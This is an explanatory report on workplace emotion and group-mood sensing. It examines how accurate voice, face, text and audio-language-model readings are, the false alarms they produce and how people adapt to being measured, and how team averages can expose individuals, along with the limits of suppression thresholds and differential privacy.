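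Quan and colleagues used data from the same debates to show how much results can depend on who is in the test data. They tried to predict people's own ratings for each five-second segment, using the 16 participants with complete recordings. In one experiment, they split the segments at random, so the same people were in the training and test data, and the model chose among all five rating levels. In another, they trained on 12 people and tested on the other four, with only two levels to choose from. The table gives the F1 scores, in per cent, for models that used one person's signals.

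| What the model used | Same people, five levels | New people, two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, for arousal | 36.0 | 56.6 |
| Voice, for valence | 36.2 | 57.7 |
| Video, for arousal | 72.7 | 55.8 |
| Video, for valence | 68.8 | 65.4 |

The video scores fell when the people were new, even though choosing between two levels should be much easier than choosing among five. The model had apparently learned how particular people looked when they gave particular ratings. The voice scores rose with the simpler task, but only to 57% or 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. Adding features that compare the two speakers raised the voice scores to about 60%. All of these figures are rough because there were only four test people.

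It is unclear whether EmoNet's affect dynamics come from the emotion labels it has to predict. *Exploring emotional climate recognition in peer conversations through bispectral features* (2025), which presents a related method from the same group, derives affect dynamics from the labels for the same time windows that its model has to classify. If EmoNet does this too, its input contains part of the answer and, like the group method of Bota and colleagues, it would need people's labels while in use. The effect on accuracy may be small. In *Emotional Climate Recognition in Speech‐Based Conversations* (2025), which presents another method in this line of work, adding affect dynamics raised accuracy on the debates from 79.0% to 81.4% for arousal and from 76.8% to 77.5% for valence.

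Even a well-designed test on these recordings would show little about a team meeting. The debaters took turns of up to two minutes, a moderator kept time, and a phone on the table faced each speaker. While one student spoke for two minutes, the other could go 24 five-second windows without speaking. Quan and colleagues attribute the weak results of their voice models to such silences. In a meeting of four, each person would be silent for even longer.

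### What a face can show

Software for reading faces first finds the face in each video frame and measures movements such as a raised cheek or a lowered brow. It then infers a feeling from those movements, and the dispute is mainly about this second step.

Park and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, which found that facial expressions lack reliability, specificity and generalisability as signs of emotion. Reliability means that people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face. If many angry people don't scowl, a program that looks for scowls will miss their anger. Specificity means that the face seldom occurs without the emotion. People also scowl when they concentrate or can't read a slide, so a program may report anger where there is none. Generalisability means that both hold across cultures and situations. A rule that works for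 actors in a studio can fail on employees who have learned to keep a pleasant face in front of clients.

These requirements are separate, and better cameras don't help with any of them. A program could measure every scowl perfectly and still be wrong about whether the person is angry. Park and colleagues add that expressions often mix several emotions and can mislead, which is one reason they recorded ordinary debates instead of asking actors to pose.

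In *Advancements in Sensors and Analyses for Emotion Sensing*, Sato (2024) describes inferring emotion categories from faces as controversial, but also reports evidence that facial activity is linked to feelings. In an experiment by Sato and Kochiyama, people watched emotional film clips while electrodes measured the muscles that pull the brows together and the corners of the mouth up. Activity in both muscles changed with how pleasant people said they felt. This supports using the face to estimate valence, or how pleasant a feeling is, without trying to distinguish anger, fear and sadness.

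That defence has limits too. Sato notes that some other studies found only weak correlations between facial muscle activity and valence. Hsu and Sato recorded faces with video and electrodes at the same time and found that the video measurements followed muscle activity but were less sensitive, so a camera may miss slight movements. An employee listening to a manager may also have more reason to hide a frown than someone watching a film.

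Quan and colleagues' results from debates fit the idea that faces are more useful for valence. On people it hadn't been trained on, their video model scored 65.4% for valence and 55.8% for arousal, and comparing the two debaters' videos raised the valence score to 71.7%. But participants rated their feelings while watching their own faces on video, which may have inflated the model's agreement with their ratings.

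*I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison for office work, between the emotions software detects in employees' faces and those the same employees report. A team using a camera-based display would have to expect the kind of error described in the title. An employee who looks angry while reading a spreadsheet affects the team's average as much as one who is angry.

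Combining faces with voices and other cues gives better results on video recordings. The Speech and Multimodal Interfaces Laboratory describes the winner of a recent competition on estimating valence and arousal in the Aff-Wild2 video collection. The system tracks the face, analyses the voice and uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to extract information about the person's behaviour. Its estimates had an average concordance correlation of 0.622 with the ratings in the test set. One component reduces the influence of stretches without speech or with unreliable signals, which would be common in a meeting. The ratings were of individual people's videos, so the score doesn't show how well the system would do with a team.

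### What transcripts add

The simplest way to score words is to look them up in a list of positive and negative terms, as Murray did with meeting comments. A chat message such as "Great, another reorganisation" scores as positive because it contains "great" and nothing on the list of negative words. "Thanks, I'll look into it" also scores as positive, though it may be only politeness. Analysing chat needs no microphone, and the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work doesn't cover written text, so this is one of the easiest forms of mood analysis for an employer to introduce.

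Language models take the whole sentence into account, which lets them handle negation and some irony. Earlier research cited by Dutta and colleagues found that they are good at telling positive from negative text but have more trouble with finer distinctions. Dutta and colleagues gave automatic transcripts of the podcast clips to a 70-billion-parameter model with no special training, and it scored a macro-F1 of 0.328. A model about a ninth of that size scored 0.285 without special training and 0.337 after training on labelled clips. Their best single voice model scored 0.377, so the transcript alone was nearly as useful as the voice, though neither worked well.

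Voice and text were useful for different emotions. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on validation data with equal numbers of clips for each emotion.

| Emotion | Best voice model | Trained text model | Five models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 62.9 | 43.3 | 62.8 |
| Sad | 51.5 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| Angry | 50.6 | 37.1 | 51.5 |
| Surprised | 37.3 | 33.5 | 42.8 |
| Neutral | 37.1 | 20.5 | 40.3 |
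| Disgusted | 31.5 | 37.3 | 36.1 |
| Afraid | 16.8 | 27.7 | 26.4 |
| Contemptuous | 13.7 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

Voice was much better than text for detecting happiness and anger, which people can hear in a laugh or a raised voice. Text was better for disgust, fear and contempt, where the topic may reveal more than the sound. The most important category for work meetings is "neutral", which was the text model's worst. Raters heard more than three quarters of the moon meetings as neutral, but the combined system scored only 40.3% on that category. A system with this weakness would label a lot of routine talk as emotional.

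### Models that mostly read

Large audio language models can answer questions about a recording in plain English, so a company could ask one whether a team sounds tense without training a model. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández et al., 2026) tested six of them this way on 3,113 podcast clips covering eight emotions. The best, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, had a macro-F1 of 0.311. Another scored 0.256, which rose to 0.357 after training on 169,000 labelled clips. The researchers' own much smaller model, trained to reproduce how listeners' votes were divided, scored 0.383, and a version that also used the transcript scored 0.402.

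These figures are not directly comparable with the competition's, because some emotions appear in more of the clips than others. The researchers' model had not been trained on these speakers, but the clips came from the part of the collection that developers use to choose between versions of a model. All six audio language models are open and have fewer than nine billion parameters, so larger commercial models may do better.

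Bellver-Soler and colleagues then checked whether the models were responding to the voice at all. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only the transcripts, and it kept 84% of its score (0.261 of 0.311). They also used 17 collections in which the words gave no clue to the emotion, mostly because actors had spoken fixed sentences in different tones. The best of the six audio language models scored 0.281 on these, compared with 0.419 for the researchers' model. The best language model scored higher than the researchers' model, 0.550 to 0.494, on four collections where the words did reveal the emotion.

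This matters for irony and politeness, where the words and the tone differ. If a colleague says "That went well" in a flat voice after a failed presentation, a model that relies mostly on words will classify the remark as pleasant. Bellver-Soler and colleagues cite earlier tests that found the same reliance on words in speech where words and tone conflicted. Their own tests used neutral sentences without sarcasm, so the results show that these models neglect tone but not how often the models would misread a sarcastic team.

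The models' stated confidence was even less useful than their answers. The researchers measured it with log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the emotion a listener chose. Lower is better: a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and 5% scores 3.0. Always giving each emotion its overall frequency, whatever the clip, would score 1.863 on average. All six audio language models did worse, scoring 2.097 or more. A display that showed "tense, 90% certain" based on such a model would add false precision to a doubtful reading.

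The answers also depended on how the researchers worded the options. When they replaced each emotion's name with a synonym and paraphrased its description, one audio language model's score on the same speech fell from 0.288 to 0.208, and their own model's score fell from 0.398 to 0.360. The choice between words such as "tense", "nervous" and "stressed" for a meeting display could therefore change its readings. In collections with emotions outside its training labels, the researchers' model could rank clips sensibly but hardly ever gave the new emotions as its answer.

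Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from using these systems. The researchers' model answered 20 questions about a 5.9-second clip in 13 milliseconds on one graphics card. At that speed, a single card could in principle process the speech of about 450 people talking at once.

### Errors that an overall score hides

An average score can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a program correctly classifies 80% of clips from native speakers and 60% of clips from second-language speakers. If native speakers provide 90% of the test clips, the overall accuracy is 78%, but the program would be right only 60% of the time for a team made up entirely of second-language speakers.

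Morgan, Dutta, Lertpetchpun, Bellver-Soler and their colleagues report emotion scores only for all participants combined, so a buyer can't tell from them whether errors are more common for women, older employees or people with a particular accent. The small studies could hardly have measured this. About 10% of the 45 participants in the moon meetings were Black, or four or five people, and the average age was 22. If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from one person to the next, a comparison between five people and the other 40 has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the researchers would miss most differences smaller than about nine points.

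Podcast collections have thousands of speakers, but in the data Lertpetchpun and colleagues received, about a quarter of the speakers accounted for roughly 80% of the material. A model trained on these clips learns mostly from people who talk for an audience, and a high score may depend heavily on voices like theirs. When the researchers also had a model predict the speaker's gender alongside the emotional ratings, its average score rose slightly, from 0.659 to 0.661. This shows that a model can learn gender fairly easily from the same speech, but not whether its emotional ratings are equally accurate for men and women.

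Training data can greatly affect how well a model performs on unfamiliar speech. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues left two smaller collections, one of acted English and one of Italian, out of their model's training data, its average score on 21 unseen collections in 13 languages fell from 0.440 to 0.362. The loss of acted speech may explain some of the drop, since many of the test collections were also acted. But a company with offices in several countries can't assume that a score from English-language podcasts applies to all of them.

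The K-EmoCon debates illustrate the problem with second-language speech. The students had to show that they spoke English competently, but not at the level of a native speaker. A student may pause to find a word, and a program trained on native speakers could treat the pause as hesitation or low energy. Automatic transcripts can add more errors if the software misidentifies accented words. To find out how often these errors happen, an employer would need recordings and private mood reports from its own second-language speakers, and would have to calculate the program's error rate for them separately.

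## How readings mislead the people who act on them

Suppose the display in the four colleagues' meeting room changes to "tense", and their manager, who isn't at the meeting, gets an alert with the same word. She knows they are discussing a delivery date with Daniel, who leads the project. She concludes that Daniel is putting too much pressure on the team and gives the project to someone else.

Her decision makes sense only if the team really was tense, its members shared the feeling, Daniel caused it, and it was doing harm. Any of these assumptions could be false without changing the alert.

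| Error | What was happening in the meeting | A better response |
|---|---|---|
| The state is wrong | The four were laughing at a story, and the program took their movement for tension | None |
| The state is right but not shared | One colleague was upset by a message from home, and the others were calm | A kind word to that colleague |
| The cause is wrong | All four were irritable because the room was hot | Opening a window |
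| The state is right but harmless | They were arguing about the date, and the argument exposed a mistake in the plan | Letting them finish |

Better sensors could reduce wrong readings, and separate readings for each member could show whether the group shares a mood. But these sensors don't measure what caused a mood or how it affects the work.

### When tense meetings are rare

A detector can be right most of the time and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company holds 200 meetings, of which 20 are tense, and its detector is right 80% of the time on both tense and calm meetings. It correctly flags 16 of the 20 tense meetings, but it also flags 36 of the 180 calm ones. Only 16 of the 52 alerts, or 31%, are correct.

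The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of meetings that are tense, s is the share of tense meetings that the detector catches, and f is the share of calm meetings that it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to the same detector in three companies with 200 meetings each.

| Tense meetings | Caught | False alarms | Correct alerts |
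|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 8 | 38 | 17% |
| 20 (10%) | 16 | 36 | 31% |
| 100 (50%) | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A vendor that tests its detector on equal numbers of tense and calm recordings, as in the balanced podcast test, could truthfully report the 80% in the last row. But when only 20 of 200 meetings are tense, the detector would have to raise no more than two false alarms, instead of 36, for about nine in ten of its alerts to be correct.

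The manager could wait for a second alert before acting. If each team is either tense in both meetings or calm in both, and the detector's errors in one meeting are unrelated to its errors in the other, 64% of the teams with two alerts would really be tense. But errors often repeat, because a colleague who frowns while reading will probably frown next week too, and a program that misjudges someone's accent will go on doing so.

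Frequent readings make false alarms more likely. A detector that takes one reading a minute takes 40 in a 40-minute meeting. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of calm minutes as "tense", and its errors were independent, it would flag about a third of calm meetings at least once.

Christopher To, who studies human resource management at Rutgers University, advises employers to ask vendors for both error rates, preferably checked by an outsider, and to compare them across protected groups. In Dunham's *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (2026), he recommends using the software to select cases for a person to review, not to decide them. His advice concerns programs that scan messages for bullying, but it applies equally to mood alerts.

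Human review has drawbacks for the people under review, though. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) describes a remote English teacher whose employer used emotion recognition software. Flags led to reviews of her calls and then to more surveillance. In the example above, 36 calm meetings would get this extra scrutiny, and a reviewer who expects a problem may well find something to criticise.

### One person's mood, or the team's

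An average can make one person's mood look like the whole team's. Suppose the display changes to "tense" when arousal is high and the team's average valence falls below −0.2. If one colleague is very upset (−1) and the other three are neutral (0), the average is −0.25. The manager would see the same word if all four were mildly unhappy, so she might send the whole team to a workshop on conflict when one person has had bad news.

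Asking the team may not show whether a reading is right. In their 2025 interviews with eight workgroups at a university, Wu and colleagues found that people had trouble separating their own mood from the group's. Someone upset may describe the whole meeting as tense, while a cheerful colleague describes it as fine. A system that looks for similar behaviour can also misjudge the person leading the discussion, because facilitators in the chair study matched the others' posture less.

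### When the room is to blame

The same interviews show how a room can affect a group's mood. The 26 participants marked when their meeting's mood had changed and explained what they thought had caused each change. One blamed hot, stale air for poor attention and a worse mood. Others mentioned shouting nearby, having to stop because other people wanted the table, and feeling cut off because they sat far from the rest. Participants described quiet, good light and fresh air as the minimum, and said a good mood also depended on things like breaks, informal talk and a clear agenda.

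Wu and colleagues asked participants to focus on their physical surroundings and analysed outside influences separately. The interviews therefore show how a room can affect mood, but not how often it does so compared with workload or a bad manager.

Larger studies of offices have found similar results. *A Cross-Sectional Survey on the Impact of Irrelevant Speech Noise on Annoyance* (Di Blasio, Shtrepi and colleagues, 2019), which covered 1,078 office workers, linked other people's conversations, phone calls and laughter to more annoyance and lower wellbeing, especially in open-plan offices. In *Turning the Mirror on the Architects*, a survey at an architecture company, open-plan staff reported irritability and trouble concentrating more often than colleagues with private offices.

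Surveys like these can't rule out that people in open-plan offices also have different jobs. *The work environment pilot* offers stronger evidence because it reports an experiment in which a technology company tried several office designs. Employees' satisfaction, enjoyment and engagement varied with the design. All three studies concern the whole working day, so they don't show how much a room changes the mood of a single meeting.

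Heat can make people irritable as well as distort sweat readings. In that case, the "tense" reading is correct, but Daniel didn't cause the tension. A company could check for this by comparing rooms. If several teams trigger alerts in one room but not in others, the room is a more likely cause than their project leads.

### Finding the cause

Programs that analyse messages can't identify causes either. According to *Employee listening* (Green, 2026), an article for human resources managers, they can detect that a team's tone has worsened but not whether the workload, a manager or a reorganisation is responsible. Keyia Burton of the consulting firm Gartner recommends combining them with direct questions. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gives the example of staff turnover rising from 8% to 10%. The figures don't show whether one poor manager caused the rise,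 so the company has to ask people whether they plan to stay, and why.

Anna Tavis of New York University, who also appears in the article, has less faith in surveys, which she considers noisy and inaccurate. She thinks data from communication systems will replace much of what surveys do now, and expects managers to arrive at check-ins with something like a dashboard of the whole team.

Questions about mood also need to cover its causes. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* points out that questionnaires don't necessarily reveal what made someone unhappy. If a colleague rates the meeting's mood as 3 out of 7, the manager still doesn't know why. She would learn more by asking what happened, although people can be wrong about causes too. They might blame the delivery date for a headache caused by stale air.

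### Useful disagreement

A tense meeting can be a good one. If an engineer objects that a plan will fail, the next ten minutes may be unpleasant for everyone but save the company months of work. The reading "tense" would be correct, the whole team would share the mood, and the work would be its cause, but a manager would still be wrong to try to prevent such moments.

For *MeetingCoach* (2021), Samrose, McDuff and colleagues surveyed 120 employees of a technology company about their problems with online meetings. Only 15% named a negative tone, while 65% said meetings failed to stick to the agenda and 46% complained of repetitive discussion. Some were unsure about measuring sentiment at all, since a meeting can be effective with a negative or neutral tone. Christopher To makes a similar point about messages, where harsh words may come from a manager setting a reasonable limit, or from people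 who trust each other and are joking.

A calm reading can be just as misleading. The calm team in the chair study was waiting for someone to come up with an idea. If a company rewards project leads for calm meetings, the leads can get them by keeping difficult subjects off the agenda.

Together, the four errors may leave few alerts that justify intervening, even when the detector is right about most meetings. Of the 52 alerts in the example above, 16 came from tense meetings. Suppose the mood was shared in 12 of those, had a cause other than the room in eight of the 12, and did harm in four of the eight. The manager would then have good reason to intervene with the team after four of the 52 alerts, or 8%. The figures of 12, eight and four are invented for illustration.

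### People who know they are being measured

People can change their expressions if they know a program is measuring them. Samrose, Rawassizadeh and Hoque (2020), in *Immediate or Reflective?*, tested this with 40 young adults in groups of four. They chose people with opposing views and had them discuss subjects such as gun control and abortion by video for 15 minutes. Half the participants privately saw live feedback on how much they talked, how loud they were, how often they and others talked over each other, and how positive their face looked. The other half had no feedback, but had watched a talk about good conversation beforehand.

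The researchers hoped that feedback would help people notice and control negative expressions. It had no significant effect on negative expressions, but people who saw the feedback had an average score of 9.9 for positive expression, compared with 27.4 for those who didn't. In interviews, they said that the topic was serious and they had tried to keep their faces neutral. They also left awkward pauses because they didn't want to raise their interruption count.

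The effects continued after the feedback stopped. In a second discussion, without any display, people who had seen feedback talked more than before, and more than those who had never had it. One participant said they had struggled not to talk too much in the first session and then talked a little too much in the second. A company that switched its display off for a week to see how people behave without it could therefore still be measuring the display's effect.

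The experiment had only ten groups, but the statistical tests treated all 40 people as independent. The feedback covered four kinds of behaviour at once, so the facial score alone may not have caused the change in expressions. The results don't show whether people felt less cheerful or only looked it.

The field trial in *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer examples of people hiding their feelings. Eighteen office workers in Switzerland and Canada used a program called Novecs, which showed them their own smiles, nods, gaze and posture. It also displayed the minutes since their last smile or nod, and one participant smiled or nodded more often to keep that number low, even when it didn't suit the conversation. Another found the reminders useful for looking happy when a supervisor assigned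 unwelcome work. Nobody else could see these readings, and the pressure to perform would presumably be greater if a manager could.

Such changes make the signal less informative. Suppose the detector relies on frowns, and people in tense meetings learn to hide half of the frowns that would have set it off. People in calm meetings frown at spreadsheets as often as before. The detector now catches 8 tense meetings instead of 16 and still raises 36 false alarms, so the share of alerts that are correct falls from 31% to 18%. The total number of alerts also falls, from 52 to 44, so the company might conclude that the mood has improved.

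Pulse and sweat are harder to control than a smile, but being measured can still affect them, since it may be stressful to know that a manager will see the result. Even private feedback can have unwelcome effects. In *Could Having Access to Real-Time Data on Your Emotions Influence Subsequent Behavior?*, a randomised trial with Japanese office workers, those who received live data on their emotions had fewer happy states and more angry and sad ones than those who didn't. These results don't support the idea that seeing one's mood improves it, though if they also came from a biometric device, they have the same weaknesses as any other reading.

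### What happened when people saw the readings

*AffectiveSpotlight* (Murali, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) tested a system that analysed the faces and head movements of audience members during online presentations. Every 15 seconds, it showed the presenter the person who had reacted most. It gave more weight to nods and signs of confusion than to sad or neutral faces. The researchers left out emotion labels so that presenters could judge the faces for themselves.

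The trial involved 117 employees of one technology company, 14 of whom presented to groups of about seven. Each presenter gave three short talks, one with the system, one with a randomly chosen face on the screen, and one with the usual Microsoft Teams layout. The random face was a control, because any large, visible face might help a presenter. The table shows average results, with ratings from 1 to 7.

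| | Most reactive face | Random face | Usual layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenter: ease of seeing reactions | 5.87 | 4.71 | 5.00 |
| Presenter: awareness of own performance | 5.47 | 4.29 | 4.43 |
| Presenter: satisfaction with the system | 5.73 | 4.93 | 4.14 |
| Audience: overall quality of the talk | 4.18 | 3.92 | 4.38 |
| Length of the talk, in seconds | 264 | 202 | 207 |

Presenters preferred the system, and the differences in their ratings were statistically significant. Their ratings of how satisfying and engaging the talk was also came closer to the audience's. But the audience didn't rate the talks significantly better. Presenters spoke for about a minute longer, which Murali and colleagues interpret as greater willingness to speak, though not every listener wants a longer talk.

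The system also showed only 40% of the listeners, compared with 87% under random selection. If two of seven people laugh and the other five look bored, it will keep switching between the two who laugh. One listener complained that a presenter kept joking because one or two people found the jokes funny. Some presenters worried that the system favoured certain faces and personalities, and one lost concentration when confused expressions appeared. So a presenter can mistake a few people's reactions for the whole room's, even without a misleading label.

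Samrose and colleagues recorded 28 regular meetings of eight teams and built MeetingCoach, a dashboard that gave people feedback after each meeting. It showed a video, a transcript, speaking times, nods and a graph of facial sentiment. People could see their own sentiment and the average for the rest of the team, but not any individual colleague's. The 23 people who completed the final survey expected the dashboard to improve their awareness of what happened in meetings (5.45 out of 7) more than it would improve the meetings' effectiveness (4.45).

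The mood features were among the least popular. In an early design, participants rated the sentiment graph 3.73 for usefulness, compared with 5.8 for the display of who spoke when. In the finished version, sentiment was neutral most of the time, so there was little to look at. One participant worried that the program would score serious faces as negative. Others wanted advice on what to do next time instead of more data. Participants used the dashboard only once, so their ratings reflect first impressions, and the trial doesn't show whether later meetings improved.

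The Novecs trial lasted longer and covered 279 meetings, 173 of them with feedback. Of the 18 participants, 13 said they had become more aware of their behaviour and eight said they had changed it during meetings. But their satisfaction with their own expressions and posture barely changed, from 3.46 out of 5 before the feedback began to 3.43 with it. Fifteen of 17 would use such a program again, at least for a while, although 12 of the 30 people recruited had dropped out, some because of technical problems.

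Participants checked a sample of Novecs's detections and found 74% correct, with smiles the most accurate at 83%. Novecs only had to detect visible behaviour, and its users could see when it was wrong. Some began to ignore the parts that made too many mistakes. A manager who gets a reading of "tense" for a meeting she didn't attend can't notice errors this way.

A later system, FaceValue, placed private, comic-style images over a person's own video to hint at how others might interpret their expressions. Park, Tang and Chevalier (2026) had 13 people each use FaceValue in five online meetings. Participants felt more aware of signals they hadn't intended, and believed that adjusting them improved communication. The evidence comes from their diaries and interviews, so it doesn't show whether colleagues understood them better.

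Simpler feedback may be more useful. *CoCo*, a summary by the university research group ROC-HCI, describes an experiment with 39 people in which automated feedback made speaking times in video calls more equal. A program can measure how long each person talks without inferring how anyone feels, and someone who has talked for 24 of 40 minutes can easily see what to change.

### Keeping the reading in the room

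Mood feedback is easiest to justify when only the team sees the display and no record is kept for anyone else. If the display changes to "tense", someone can ask whether the others want a break. With four people per meeting, spending a minute on each of the 36 false alarms in the earlier example would take a total of 2.4 working hours over 200 meetings, and nobody would lose a project because of a false alarm.

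The team is also better placed than an absent manager to find the cause of a reading and decide whether it matters. Members can feel that the room is hot, and they know whether their argument is useful. They may also discover that only one of them is upset, if that person is willing to say so.

That willingness depends on who else is in the room. In three of the eight groups that Wu and colleagues interviewed, one or two supervisors took part in the meeting, so they would also see anything displayed to the team. One participant doubted that people would want a supervisor to see their discomfort during a difficult conversation. Showing each person feedback privately avoids this, but it can't help a group talk about a shared mood.

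Other errors remain wherever the reading is displayed. If a sensor misclassifies laughter as tension, the team will see the wrong reading too, and the word "tense" may make people wonder which of them is angry. They may also start adjusting their facial expressions for the display, as some Novecs users did even in private. Showing an ambiguous image instead of a word would make wrong readings less disruptive but correct ones harder to use.

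A team could get some of the same benefit without sensors if someone asked halfway through each meeting how it was going. To find out whether mood sensing adds anything, researchers would have to compare prompts that follow a "tense" reading with the same number of prompts at random times. AffectiveSpotlight made that kind of comparison for presentations by showing random faces, but the MeetingCoach and Novecs trials did not.

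## What a team average reveals about its members

Many employers will want the team's mood on a manager's screen as well as on a display in the room. They can promise to show only the team's score. Microsoft's Viva Insights analyses employees' emails, calls and meetings, and Microsoft says individuals "can never be identified" from the metrics it gives managers. Viva Insights doesn't measure mood, but a company selling mood sensors could make the same promise.

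A system that produces a team score can expose team members at three points. It first records each person's signals, such as 40 minutes of pulse data. It then usually turns each recording into an individual estimate, for instance a valence of 0.6 for one colleague and −0.8 for another. Finally, it publishes the average, which can itself reveal information about individuals. Even if the manager sees only the average, the recordings and individual estimates may still be on a server, where an administrator or a hacker could access them. Some models estimate the group's mood directly, without scoring each person, but they still need the recordings.

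### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose valence runs from −1 to 1 and a team of five has an average of 0.20. One member, Maya, misses the next meeting, and the other four average 0.45. The five scores added up to 5 × 0.20, or 1.00, and the four add up to 4 × 0.45, or 1.80. If nobody's mood has changed, the difference is Maya's score:

5 × 0.20 − 4 × 0.45 = −0.80

Both averages look mildly pleasant, but together they show that Maya was miserable. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) give a similar example in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*. A company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, hires one more person and updates the figure to $505,000. Anyone can now work out that the new employee earns $630,000.

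Unlike salaries, moods change from one week to the next, and the subtraction multiplies any change in the other four people's average by four. If they were 0.1 happier at the second meeting, Maya's score comes out 0.4 too low. If their average varies between meetings with a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical error in Maya's score is about 1.1, which makes a single comparison useless on a scale only two points wide. But a dashboard with a long history allows many comparisons. With 25 meetings that Maya attended and 25 that she missed, the error in her average score would fall to about 0.23, if the meetings are independent.

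Comparing two group averages to find one person's score works best within a single meeting. If Maya leaves after 20 minutes and the display updates a minute later, the others' moods have had little time to change. A manager who can filter one meeting by location can compare the whole team's average with that of "everyone in the office" and get the exact score of the only remote participant.

A manager can learn about every member from an extreme average, without any subtraction. If five people average −0.9, their scores add up to −4.5. The lowest possible score is −1, so even if four of them scored that, the fifth scored −0.5. The manager therefore knows that all five were unhappy.

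#### Hiding small groups

The usual defence is a minimum group size. Viva Glint, Microsoft's staff survey product, hides scores for groups with fewer than five respondents by default, according to Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*. This rule would protect Maya by hiding the average of her four colleagues. It would not protect her in a team of six, because the averages with and without her would both cover at least five people.

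When too few people in a group respond for Viva Glint to show its results, it also hides the next smallest group. In one of Microsoft's examples, only one person in the Executives department has responded, so the report leaves out the Support department too. Otherwise, a reader could work out the Executives' result by subtracting the visible departments from the company's total. Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds* says this prevents people from guessing scores "using simple math". The minimum is five responses, but customers can lower it to three or four.

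The second department stays visible if it has at least 400 responses, but rounding can reduce the risk to individuals. If a company rounds averages on the −1 to 1 scale to two decimal places, one person's score calculated from the averages of 401 people and the other 400 could be off by up to four points in either direction. In Maya's case, the same rounding means the result could be off by only 0.045.

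A minimum of five people makes little sense for a meeting-room display, because many meetings are smaller. The chair study had 46 participants in 14 groups of three to five, so at most two groups can have had five members, and the rule would have hidden the mood of at least 12.

Combining people's data also offers limited protection when a company publishes many statistics about the same people. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) demonstrate this in *DeSIA* with counts from US census data. Their program searches for a set of personal records that fits all the published counts. These records include a value for the target's sensitive trait. The program then rules out that value and searches again. If no other value fits, the first must be right, and if several fit, the program estimates which is most likely. It correctly identified 14% of the people who had a sensitive trait and wrongly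 assigned the trait to 0.1% of those who didn't. The attacker had to know the target's other traits, such as age and sex, which a manager usually knows about her staff.

Small groups are also more vulnerable to other attacks. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (2017) tested whether an attacker could tell if a person's movements were part of published location totals. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right, the average privacy loss was 0.54 for groups of five and 0.12 for groups of 300.

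### Adding noise to the average

Differential privacy protects people by adding enough random error, or noise, to a published result that one person's data barely changes what anyone sees. If two versions of the same meeting differ only in Maya's score, the probability of publishing any given result in one version can be at most e^ε times its probability in the other, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and at ε = 0 the result can't depend on the data at all.

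With ε = 1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 2.7. If the manager initially thought Maya was equally likely to be happy or unhappy, one published average could make the manager at most 73% sure of either, even if the manager knew everyone else's score.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the greatest change that one person could cause. Maya's score can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so she can move the average of n people by at most 2/n. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a scale of 2/(nε). The standard deviation is √2 times the scale:

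standard deviation of the noise = 2√2 / (n × ε)

For ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57 for five people and 0.014 for 200. If the manager tried the subtraction with two noisy averages, her estimate of Maya's score would have a standard deviation of 4, so she would learn almost nothing about it.

She would also learn little about the team. With a true average of 0.20, a team of five would appear to have a negative mood about 30% of the time, while a group of 200 with the same average would almost never do so. In its 2025 guidelines on differential privacy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also warns that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

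This method requires employees to trust whoever collects the exact scores and adds the noise. Each person's device can instead add noise before sending anything, but that noise has to hide the full range of the person's scores, which makes the average much less accurate. The table shows the standard deviation of the error in the average for ε = 1.

| People | Noise added once, to the average | Noise added by each device |
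|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.20 |

#### Repeated readings

All these figures are for a single reading. If the display gives 40 readings and the mood doesn't change, anyone can average them and reduce the noise for five people from 0.57 to 0.09. The privacy losses therefore add up, and 40 readings with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 40, which is too high to protect anyone.

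To keep the total privacy loss at 1, each reading could account for only a fortieth of it. The noise for five people would then have a standard deviation of 22.6 on a scale two points wide. For 200 people it would be 0.57, the same as for five people if only one reading were taken. More refined ways of adding up the losses allow less noise, but still too much for a minute-by-minute display to be useful for five people. Differential privacy can work for a large department's annual figure, but not for the mood of a small meeting.

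Microsoft's promise that individuals can "never" be identified is too strong, because differential privacy limits what someone can learn but doesn't reduce it to nothing. The strength of the protection depends on ε and on how many metrics a company publishes about the same people. Microsoft's *Differential privacy*, which describes an older version of the product, includes the more accurate claim that nobody can establish an individual's activity with certainty.

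### What colleagues' data reveal

Differential privacy limits what others can learn about a person from that person's own data, but not what they can learn from everyone else's. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who takes part in a medical study in the 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer raises his premiums. This harms him, but it would have happened even if he had stayed out of the study, so it isn't a violation of differential privacy.

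Group mood makes it easier to infer one member's mood from the others', because members share it by definition. If a team usually shares a mood and four of its five members are clearly unhappy, the fifth is probably unhappy too. Refusing a sensor would not prevent this inference. In the video-watching experiment that Bota and colleagues analysed, the other viewers' labels predicted whether a person's feelings were pleasant better than that person's own heart and skin signals did.

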